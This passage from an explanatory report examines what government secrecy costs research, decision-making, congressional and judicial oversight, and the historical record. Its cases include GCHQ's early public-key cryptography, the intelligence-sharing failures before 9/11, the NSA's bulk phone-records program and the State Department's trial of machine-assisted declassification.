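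Fewer patents in one field may mean more in another if inventors switch fields. Gross found that the fields with the highest rates of wartime secrecy grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the total loss may have been limited. But no comparable fields were free of secrecy, so no one can say how fast these fields would have grown without it.

Finally, these inventors had applied for patents, so they expected their work to become public. Much classified research would never have reached a journal or a patent office even without classification. Assuming that all secret science suffers a 40 percent loss would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

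### How long technical secrets last

The benefit of secrecy depends on how long others take to discover the same thing. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for as long as five years, and that others might well learn it within one, through spying or their own research. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb who supported a strong defense.

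The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* reports that the task force concluded the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. The cut would come from both classifying less and declassifying sooner, so the figure doesn't mean that 90 percent of the secrets had been needless from the start. The members thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but they judged it impractical.

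These were the opinions of experienced people, who did not test them on a sample of secrets. With the hydrogen bomb, the time other countries took to catch up varied widely. The United States tested its first full design in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later, Britain after five years, China after 15 and France after 16. Building a weapon takes longer than learning how it works, so some of those countries may have known the main idea much earlier. Still, secrecy may keep slowing other countries after it has stopped slowing the strongest rival.

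The default classification term of 10 years is at least twice as long as the task force expected most technical secrets to last. If the task force was right, current classification periods are too long for these secrets, and during the extra years secrecy would mainly hold back Americans without clearances.

A quarter-century later, the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification Policy and Practice* (1995) reached a similar conclusion. The department is responsible for Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The council's committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for a small set of clearly defined secrets and much less secrecy around everything else. The recommendation included no measurement of how much research had been lost to the department's secrecy.

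### The same discovery twice

Public-key cryptography is the best-known case of scientists repeating secret work. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realized that they might not need to. A recipient could give everyone a public key for encrypting messages and keep a separate private key for reading them.

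Ellis had no practical way to do this, but a colleague, Clifford Cocks, found one in 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a small example of the form that later became standard, the recipient multiplies 3 by 11 and publishes the result, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors can easily find the private number, 7. No one in the 1970s could have factored such a product if it were hundreds of digits long.

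In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this work secret and made little use of it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys in 1976, together with a method much like Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the method now known as RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. Companies built secure web browsing and online payments on the published versions, even though the National Security Agency had tried to restrict academic work on cryptography. GCHQ did not reveal its discoveries until 1997.

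The researchers at Stanford and MIT caught up with GCHQ in only two to six years, which fits the Seitz task force's estimate fairly well. Repeating the work took a handful of academics and little equipment. The delay may have done the public little harm, because few people had a use for online payments before the 1990s. Publication was valuable mainly because it let thousands of outsiders attack the methods, improve them and find uses that GCHQ had not pursued.

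MIT patented RSA in the United States and held the patent until 2000. If Cocks had published the method in 1973 instead of keeping it secret, MIT probably could not have patented it, and companies could have used it without a license.

GCHQ did gain something by waiting. Its job included reading other countries' messages, which publication would have helped those countries protect. A few years' delay may have been valuable, although there is no public estimate of how valuable. The case is also unusual because outsiders made the same discovery and GCHQ later disclosed its own. Secret discoveries that no one has repeated don't appear in such histories.

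### What secret programs have achieved

Secrecy hasn't prevented major technical advances. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years. In the 1950s Lockheed's Skunk Works, a secret aircraft workshop, quickly developed a plane that could photograph the Soviet Union. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy called the secrecy around that work a notable success. In both cases, secrecy denied an adversary time to copy the technology or prepare a defense.

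Unlike most secret research, these programs had large budgets, urgent goals, and the government as a guaranteed customer. The Manhattan Project could also recruit many of the world's best physicists, so it lost less by excluding outsiders. Even so, Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory, although the project's military head would have preferred to keep the groups apart.

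Gross's wartime results fit this explanation. Secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations to inventions by government research contractors, who could get permission to share their work with trusted people, especially military suppliers. Inventions by firms without such contracts lost citations. Secret research can therefore progress well when enough of the people who could use it are cleared to see it. This is harder to arrange for a technology with many civilian uses, because officials can't know in advance who will find the next use.

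The Seitz task force credited the government's 1946 decision to release wartime research with strengthening the American lead in microwave electronics and computers. Those fields also received generous military funding after the war, so openness was not the only cause.

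## What secrecy costs government decisions and public debate

Secrecy keeps information from a government's own officials as well as its enemies. Officials who lack part of the evidence can make bad decisions, and outside experts can't correct mistakes in documents they aren't allowed to read. People may also trust a claim too much because it is secret.

Most of the evidence for these effects comes from cases that investigators examined because something had gone wrong. Such cases can show how secrecy damages a decision, but not how often it does. If secrecy spoiled 50 decisions and improved 100 others, investigators would find harm in the 50 failures, and no one would investigate the 100 successes. No one has measured the average effect, and the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy doubted that anyone could measure such harm precisely.

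### What the FBI did not learn before September 11

In January 2000 the CIA tracked a suspected al Qaeda member, Khalid al Mihdhar, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The agency knew that Mihdhar had an American visa. In March it learned that another of the travelers, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist until August 2001, and both took part in the September 11 hijackings.

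The 9/11 Commission reconstructed a meeting in New York on June 11, 2001, at which an analyst from FBI headquarters showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating al Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole. The agents asked why someone had been following the people in them. The analyst had read National Security Agency (NSA) reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognized from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not mention their contents.

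A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. No one asked him about them, and he didn't mention them. He later told investigators that he wasn't authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

In late August an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the old cables and understood them, and the FBI began to look for the two men. When one of the Cole agents asked to join the search, the headquarters analyst told him that the rules did not allow it. She also believed he had to destroy his copy of the search request because it contained NSA information. She had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the NSA had already approved giving him the information. The FBI instead assigned the search to an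 agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and gave him 30 days to start.

In *How to Do It?*, the chapter of its report on reorganizing the government, the 9/11 Commission criticized the rule that people may see a secret only if they can show a need to know it. The rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need the information.

Suppose two reports reveal a plot only to someone who reads both, and each report goes to 50 analysts chosen at random from 1,000. The chance that at least one analyst receives both is about 93 percent. If each report goes to only ten analysts, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The shorter lists reduce the number of people who could leak each report by four-fifths, but they reduce the chance of discovering the plot by nearly nine-tenths. In practice, agencies choose recipients by subject, which works only for connections they expect.

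The commissioners proposed that agencies separate the information in a report from the details of how they got it. Many more people could then read the information, and anyone who wanted the details would have to make a recorded request.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and did nothing. The warning on the NSA reports came from rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, and those rules would have applied however few documents the government classified. Even those rules don't fully explain the failure. The Federation of American Scientists describes a study by the commission's staff that rejected the attorney general's attempt to blame the failure on Justice Department memos from 1995. The commissioners considered poor sharing a symptom of having no one in charge of each case. They also thought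 investigators who started looking in late August would have needed luck to find the two men in time.

The government also told the public very little. In August 2001 immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. FBI headquarters told its Minneapolis office not to give aviation officials the fuller report that one of the office's agents had written. The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about the arrest and a possible hijacking might have derailed the September 11 plot.

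Steven Aftergood wrote in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that intelligence agencies had told the president in the 1990s about al Qaeda plans to hijack airplanes. He argued that wider knowledge of those plans might have brought permanent changes in airport security. The 9/11 Commission also believed that a president would have had more options if the public had known how dangerous al Qaeda was becoming. Both are guesses about what would have happened. If they are right, better sharing inside the government would have prevented only part of the harm, because the public would still not have known how serious the threat was.

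### VENONA and President Truman

In December 1946, American army codebreakers working on a project called VENONA read the first of many Soviet messages about spying in the United States. In the *Chairman's Foreword* to his commission's report, Moynihan used VENONA to show how agencies gain power by withholding secrets from each other. He compared the government to a market in which an agency gives up a secret only in exchange for something else.

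From 1948 the army passed the messages to the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept most of them in his vault. The CIA didn't learn of the project until 1952. The messages showed that Communists had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, and the army and the FBI apparently didn't trust the CIA with them.

Moynihan wrote that President Truman was not informed either, but the evidence for this is thinner. He relied on an official history by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who found no definitive evidence that Truman was told. They noted that Truman kept dismissing spying charges against people who appeared in the messages, and inferred that he either was never briefed or did not grasp what the project meant. Moynihan was firmer in his 1998 book *Secrecy*. He held that senior army generals had decided not to tell the president, according to Weinstein's review, *The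 Cult of Secrecy*. The lack of a record fits that account but doesn't prove it, because someone could have told Truman in conversation.

Good evidence would have helped Truman, because some of the accusations that reached his circle were far-fetched. In May 1946 Hoover sent one of the president's confidants a list of about 14 supposed members of a Soviet spy ring. Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, was at the top, and Alger Hiss, whom VENONA later implicated, was well below him. Moynihan thought the absurd names had discredited the accurate ones.

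The Soviet Union learned of VENONA about four years before the CIA did. William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, revealed it to Moscow in 1948, and from 1949 the Soviet spy Kim Philby received summaries of the translations as a British liaison officer in Washington.

Benson and Warner concluded that the secrecy did political harm. Some Americans suspected that the government was leaving known spies at large, while others thought it was making scapegoats of innocent people, and neither side could see the evidence. Benson and Warner still judged that continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, when military leaders wanted to keep any codebreaking advantage they had. That defense is weaker after 1950, the year the government discovered what Weisband had done. The NSA did not begin releasing the messages until 1995.

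Secrecy probably harmed public debate more than it hindered the pursuit of spies. Weinstein, who had worked in Soviet intelligence archives, wrote that most of the Soviet networks had already been dismantled in 1945 because of two defections.

### The Iranian revolution

Governments can also miss a crisis even when the right people have the information. The United States did not foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, a close ally, in 1979. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, used software to study State Department records of the period, including cables to and from American posts in Iran. They measured the flow and tone of messages, and also read documents and memoirs in the conventional way. Officials in Iran had reported the protests but did not stress how serious they were until it was too late, and officials in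 Washington were distracted by other events.

Neither finding suggests that secrecy was the cause. A National Security Archive survey of formerly classified records (2019) also shows that analysts and diplomats sometimes gave policymakers considerable detail, which complicates the usual account of total failure. If the records had stayed closed, outsiders might easily have blamed secrecy or a lack of information, when the larger problems seem to have been emphasis and attention.

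### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on whether to authorize war with Iraq, the CIA published a White Paper on Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was the unclassified version of a newly completed classified National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment that American intelligence agencies produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two and found striking differences.

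The table shows some of the main ones.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs in general | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500, but "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons, with no mention of how little the agencies knew |
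| Nuclear program | State Department's intelligence bureau sees no compelling case for a comprehensive effort to get a bomb | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding the program, with no account of the bureau's dissent |
| Imported aluminum tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagree that they are for enrichment, with no agency named |
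| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of the doubt |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by several methods | Adds that Iraq could potentially use them against the American homeland |

The Energy Department's dissent mattered because the department employed the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment. The White Paper said that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but did not say that the department's experts were among them.

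In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported on both versions and concluded that eliminating the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. But some of the doubts may never have been in the White Paper. The National Security Archive found a draft of the paper from July 2002, about two months before Congress insisted on the estimate it supposedly summarized.

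The classified version was also wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. Publishing the doubts would have shown outside engineers and weapons inspectors where the argument was weakest, and they could have concentrated on those points before the war, although publication would not have given the public the right answer.

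Much of what the public didn't see was probably needlessly secret. The words "we judge" and the fact that one department disagreed with another don't reveal a spy or satellite. The government released the estimate's key findings in July 2003 (National Security Archive, 2004). Saddam Hussein's government had fallen by then, so disclosure carried less risk than it would have the previous October. But it is hard to see what Iraq could have gained in 2002 from learning that American agencies were unsure.

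### Why people trust secret information

Officials can also give information less weight because it is public. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found them hugely optimistic about the future under Fidel Castro. He reported that they were unlikely to abandon their "overwhelming allegiance" to Castro. American agencies received the study, and the Cuban embassy ordered ten copies. A year later the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was meant to set off a popular revolt, but no revolt came. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified.

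*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reported three psychology experiments on whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. A press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), gives the details of the first two.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of four foreign politicians and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support each one's campaign. The researchers told some participants that the unfavorable fact had been classified and the favorable one was public, and told the others the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the unfavorable fact was described as classified and 3.01 when the favorable one was. Switching the labels therefore moved the average rating by 0.48 points, or 12 percent of the scale's four-point range.

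The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on a proposed sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council. Fifty-six students read both, but each student saw only one of them stamped as formerly secret. Students rated the quality of the council's paper at an average of 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public.

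In the third experiment, participants all read the same 1978 council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some of them that it had been secret and others that it had always been public. Van Boven and Judd wrote in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, that people who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate, important and useful. They also judged the council's decisions wiser.

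The effect is modest. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on the 11-point scale, a smaller gap than the one for the council's paper. A difference of that size could change a close decision but would rarely outweigh strong evidence.

It is less clear how far the results apply to officials. The participants were students and online volunteers, who seldom handle secrets. Officials who read secrets every day may be less impressed by them, or more impressed, like the general who read only documents marked Top Secret. Travers and colleagues also accepted that secret information is sometimes better, so trusting it can be a sensible rule of thumb. It was a mistake in the experiments because the labels the researchers assigned carried no information about quality.

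The same tendency may give governments an advantage in public debate. Officials can anonymously leak secret information that supports their case while the evidence against it stays classified, and the public can't check the claim. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which draws on two survey experiments, reports that statements from unnamed officials can raise public support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed.

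### How secrecy can improve decisions

Advisers who must speak in public may offer only safe opinions and settle on a policy too early. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy valued secrecy partly because it lets officials explore tentative ideas and discard bad ones. Secrecy can also protect officials who argue against a policy their superiors favor. War on the Rocks similarly argues that advisers are more likely to tell leaders unwelcome truths if they can do so quietly.

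When officials doubt that a secret will be kept, they may stop writing things down. In 1994 President Clinton decided not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia through Croatia, and no one put the decision in writing. The deputy secretary of state later told senators that officials often kept sensitive matters off paper because anything written down was more likely to become public. Weak secrecy can therefore leave later officials and historians with a poorer record than strong secrecy followed by release.

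Secrecy is also essential to surprise in war, and it can help in negotiations. The secret talks before Nixon's 1972 trip to China, one of the Moynihan Commission's examples, let the two governments explore an agreement before opponents in either country could organize against it. The commission also cited John Jay, who argued in the *Federalist* papers that preparations are usually the part of a negotiation that needs the most secrecy. Research by the political scientist Austin Carson, described by the University of Chicago (2020), suggests that governments can also use secrecy to calm a conflict, because leaders who keep a clash quiet face less public pressure to retaliate.

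Spies and informants depend on secrecy for their lives, as the Ames case showed. Exposing them also makes others less willing to help.

These examples are as selective as the examples of failure, because the commission chose them to show secrecy working. It also had fewer to choose from, because most of the recent wartime successes were still classified.

The public seems to accept some of these reasons and not others. In a survey experiment reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people generally disliked secret talks. They were more tolerant when secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when a government used it to avoid criticism at home.

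How long secrecy is useful depends on the secret. Attack plans no longer need it for surprise once the attack begins, and most negotiating positions lose their value when the parties sign, but an informant may need protection for life. It is harder to say how long secrecy should last to protect candor. Advisers may hold back today if they expect their words to become public next year, even if the decision will have been made by then. But the commission warned that long secrecy hides who opposed a policy that failed, so the officials who gave the best advice may never get credit for it.

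## What secrecy costs oversight, the courts and the historical record

Congress, judges and historians can catch mistakes that an agency misses or hides, but only if they see the evidence. The agency that classified the evidence usually has a large say in whether they see it.

### Who in Congress may know

Members of Congress automatically get security clearances when they are elected, according to an Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. But each committee controls the secrets it holds, so a clearance doesn't entitle members to read everything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated in May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee opens its files to any representative with a clearance and a need to know. The House Intelligence Committee can turn away representatives who aren't on the committee,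 offer them only a briefing, or forbid them to take notes or bring staff. The executive branch can also ask the committee to limit access.

The limits on staff may matter more, since members depend on aides to read long technical and legal documents. A representative can have two cleared aides in their personal office, but neither can see sensitive compartmented information, which includes much of the intelligence from spies, satellites and intercepts. In the Senate, one aide in each office could qualify for that access at the Top Secret level, according to Roll Call's *In wake of Pentagon leak, antiquated staff clearance system* (2023).

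Opponents of wider access argued that more clearances could endanger national security, especially after the arrest of Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old with a high-level clearance whom prosecutors accused of posting secret documents online. One more cleared aide for each of the 435 representatives would add only about one person for every 7,000 who could classify documents in 2006. But foreign spies may find a congressional aide a more attractive target than most of those people.

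For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may notify only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight, instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. By custom, agencies may limit notice of other highly sensitive intelligence activities to the four committee leaders. The Pentagon also keeps a few "waived" programs from most members of the committees that oversee it.

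In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on NSA surveillance that included the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard.

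### The telephone records program

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, began approving the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Each day, phone companies gave the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said.

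If the NSA had reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further step. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to about a million others.

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009. That December the Department of Justice (2009) sent the House Intelligence Committee a short paper about the program for all members to read. Members could read it only in a secure room with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away, and most could not bring an aide.

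The paper disclosed that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by the companies involved, but it contained no legal analysis of how a law about relevant records could justify collecting nearly all of the companies' call records. The department described violations of the court's rules as technical problems and human error, although the court had written nine months earlier that the NSA's practices "were never adequately designed to comply" with those rules.

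Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011. Before the second vote, the Senate Intelligence Committee showed senators an updated paper, but its House counterpart did not offer it to the whole House. Representatives first elected in 2010 therefore voted without having seen either version, as International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* reported. Dutch Ruppersberger, the House committee's senior Democrat, defended the decision in remarks quoted in *Shorter Rupp* (2013), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, saying a briefing was an appropriate way to tell members what the paper contained. But a briefing helps only those who attend and know what to ask, and members who missed it had no document to read later.

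On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* revealed the program, using a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Seven weeks later the House came within 12 votes of cutting off its funding. In 2011 the House had extended the law by 250 votes to 153. The two votes are only roughly comparable, because an election had changed the membership and the 2011 vote also covered other surveillance powers.

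In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those linked to a particular number or other specific search term.

By then the public also knew how little the program had achieved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, had studied it using classified files. The board's chairman told the House Judiciary Committee that the board knew of no investigation into a threat against the country whose outcome the phone records had materially changed (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

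The board had examined 12 cases that intelligence agencies counted as successes. In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, but the FBI had nearly always found the same information itself. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. The records arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

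In its 2009 paper, the Justice Department had called the collection "a vital capability". Its main example was Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who called a suspected terrorist facility in Yemen from San Diego without the NSA realizing he was in the United States. The board answered that the NSA already knew the Yemeni number, and that the government could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to it without collecting everyone else's.

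Two of the five board members opposed ending the program. They thought foiled plots were too narrow a test, since the records might prove valuable in a future emergency. This is a reasonable objection to judging any intelligence program by its past results alone. But members of Congress had read a different argument in the secure room, and they could not have tested either one without the case files.

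Secrecy therefore kept Congress from casting an informed vote in 2011, and may have prolonged by several years an intrusive program that produced few results. It may have hurt the NSA too. In 2014 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told *The Daily Beast* that the government would have avoided the controversy if it had been open about the program from the start. Snowden also took documents about many other operations, so this case isn't evidence that his leaks as a whole were harmless.

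### What judges could not see

The surveillance court heard only from the government. Former judges of the court told the board that this was fine for individual warrants, but that opposing arguments would have helped them greatly when they ruled on new programs. In August 2013, more than seven years after first approving the phone program, the court issued its first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it.

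Other courts could not easily step in, because people rarely have standing to challenge surveillance they can't prove. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different NSA program on those grounds. The leaked order then named a Verizon company, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The legal question was difficult, and several judges had reached the opposite conclusion, but no opponent of the program had been able to argue it in court before the leak.

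Even when people can sue, the government may withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission.

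The trial judge offered to read the report in private. When the government refused, he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling, six to three. It held that the head of a department must claim the privilege personally and that a judge must decide whether the circumstances justify it. But it also held that the judge should not insist on seeing the document if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

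The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 a daughter of one of the engineers found it through the internet. The report described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own instructions required, but it gave no technical details of the secret equipment. The families concluded that the Air Force had misled the Supreme Court to hide its negligence, and they sued again.

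In 2005 an appeals court rejected their claim of fraud. It accepted that the Air Force could have meant that the report would reveal weaknesses of the B-29 itself, as well as the secret equipment. This is plausible because the Air Force still flew the plane and the Soviet Union had built a copy of it. But the court was deciding whether officials had lied, which is harder to prove than whether they had claimed too much. If the trial judge had read the report in 1950, he could have weighed the danger of disclosure against the evidence of negligence.

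*Reynolds* is unusual because outsiders eventually saw the disputed document. Most evidence withheld under the privilege stays secret, so no one knows how often the government's claims are justified. The privilege can also end a lawsuit. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had mistakenly seized him and then mistreated him. Five years later, in a case against Macedonia, the European Court of Human Rights found his account proven.

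The Pentagon Papers case allows a similar check, because the Supreme Court let the newspapers publish. In June 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold had given the court a sealed brief listing 11 items in the secret history that he considered especially dangerous to publish. In *The Washington Post* in 1989, Griswold wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security from the publication".

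Griswold's admission is strong evidence because it went against his own case, but it covers only what appeared in print. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, had held back the volumes on peace negotiations, which he considered the most sensitive. Griswold might also have been unable to see some kinds of harm, such as a foreign official deciding to say less.

### Whether closed oversight is enough

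Supporters of secrecy can answer that cleared committees and inspectors general can find abuses without telling the public. These bodies can read secret files and question the people who wrote them, which reporters usually can't. Closed oversight also partly worked for the NSA's collection of phone records. Government reviewers discovered that the agency had broken the surveillance court's rules and secretly reported the violations to the court and the intelligence committees. The court then imposed new safeguards, also in secret.

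Those reviews examined whether the NSA was following the rules. The larger questions of whether the law allowed the program and whether it was useful got a full independent examination only after the leak. The oversight board had existed on paper as an independent agency since 2007 but had no full-time chairman until Medine took office a week before the first story. Its part-time members had already made a different surveillance law a priority. They turned to the phone records after 13 senators, responding to the news, asked for an unclassified report.

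Members of Congress who learn a secret may also be unable to use it. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not disclose the interpretation. In *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* (2016), Blanton recalled that Representative George Brown had resigned from the House Intelligence Committee because he saw commercial uses for satellite images but, as a member, was not free to discuss them.

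Inspectors general cannot always publish their findings in full. *Testimony of Scott Amey about the Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* describes a case in which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general objected after the Transportation Security Administration marked parts of his 2015 report on airport computers as sensitive. The office that had applied the markings ruled on his objection and upheld them. Congress received the full report, but the public got a censored one. The markings applied to unclassified information, but an agency that judges its own classification decisions has the same conflict of interest.

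Access alone doesn't make overseers diligent. In 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that Congress had seldom questioned how intelligence agencies spent their money (quoted in ACLU 2011). Publicity gives members of Congress a reason to ask, because voters and opponents may hold them responsible for the answer. The 9/11 Commission observed that the work of journalists and watchdog groups often prompts congressional oversight.

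These cases can't show how often closed oversight fails, because many of its successes remain secret. Public oversight is also possible without publishing everything. The board recommended that the government disclose the purpose and legal basis of surveillance programs that affect Americans, while keeping targets and operational details secret. Under that rule, Congress could have openly debated in 2011 whether the NSA should collect everyone's phone records.

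### Why old secrets come out late

Historians can examine decisions that Congress and the courts never saw, but they must wait for the records. Automatic declassification after 25 years doesn't guarantee release, because agencies search the records before the deadline for information they want to exempt.

A file that mentions several agencies' secrets can stall for much longer. The National Archives has no authority to declassify other agencies' records, so it sends them back to the agency that wrote them, which may send parts to other agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute piece proposed letting the Archives release records on its own once they are 25 years old.

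Reviewers sometimes disagree about what to withhold, and the same reviewer can make inconsistent decisions. In November 2016 the military's Joint Staff blacked out parts of a 1986 paper on strategy toward the Soviet Union that another Pentagon office had released in full six years earlier. Blanton also described a White House email that one experienced reviewer censored twice, little more than a week apart. He removed the middle the first time and the top and bottom the second, and later explained that different stories had been in the news. Blanton's organization fights for the release of records and chose striking examples, but the examples show how a single cautious reader can hold up a document.

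According to ISOO, only 390 of the 1,384 full-time equivalent staff that agencies reported for fiscal year 2024, or 28 percent, worked on automatic declassification. Another 539 handled Freedom of Information Act requests, and most of the rest dealt with other requests, court cases and manuscript reviews.

The same piece from the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested that agencies spend 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification. Based on the 2017 total, that would be about $1.8 billion a year, more than six times the estimated cost of the current staff.

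Electronic records are making the backlog worse. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the State Department's review program, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that his staff reviewed just over 100,000 diplomatic cables a year, and that by 2030 they would have to review more than 650,000. The George W. Bush presidential library holds 80 terabytes of digital records, about 20 times as much as Clinton's, though not all of it is classified.

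In 2022, the department began testing AI software that gave each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 meant the cable resembled ones reviewers had released, and a score near 1 meant it resembled ones they had kept secret. People reviewed the cables with scores in between.

On its first pass through 121,536 cables from 1998, the software marked 60 percent for release and 1 percent for continued secrecy, and left 39 percent undecided. After reviewers checked a small sample and the team retrained the software on the results, the undecided share fell to 8 percent (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*). People ultimately decided only 20 percent of the cables, which saved more than 80 percent of the time a full manual review would have taken. The department was willing to release 98 percent of the cables.

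In the second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of the software's release decisions. If that rate held for all the cables it marked for release, reviewers would have disagreed about roughly 550. The department must decide whether the time saved is worth that risk. Human review has risks too. Reviewers agreed with the retrained software on only 58 percent of the cables it marked to stay secret, and the team found that the reviewers had misread the guidance.

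The savings may do little more than keep up with the growth in cables. If software cuts the work by 80 percent, reviewing 650,000 cables would take as much labor as reviewing 130,000 by hand, slightly more than the 1998 total. Cables are also the easiest records to review automatically because, unlike emails and their attachments, they have a consistent format. The software is used only to decide whether the State Department's own information can be released, so a cable containing CIA information still has to go to the CIA.

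The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) spent part of 2025 studying similar tools at the CIA and other agencies. In January 2026 it held a public meeting at the Capitol about records of the September 11 attacks. The board wants the government to release the 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings and 17 of the commission's interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. The commission had wanted the public to see these records.

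Members of both chambers have also asked the board to review particular records. In May 2026 the board expected to send its recommendations to the president by the end of the year and asked for stable funding. Agency records from 2001 reach their 25-year deadline on December 31, 2026.

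## Earlier attempts to control research done outside government

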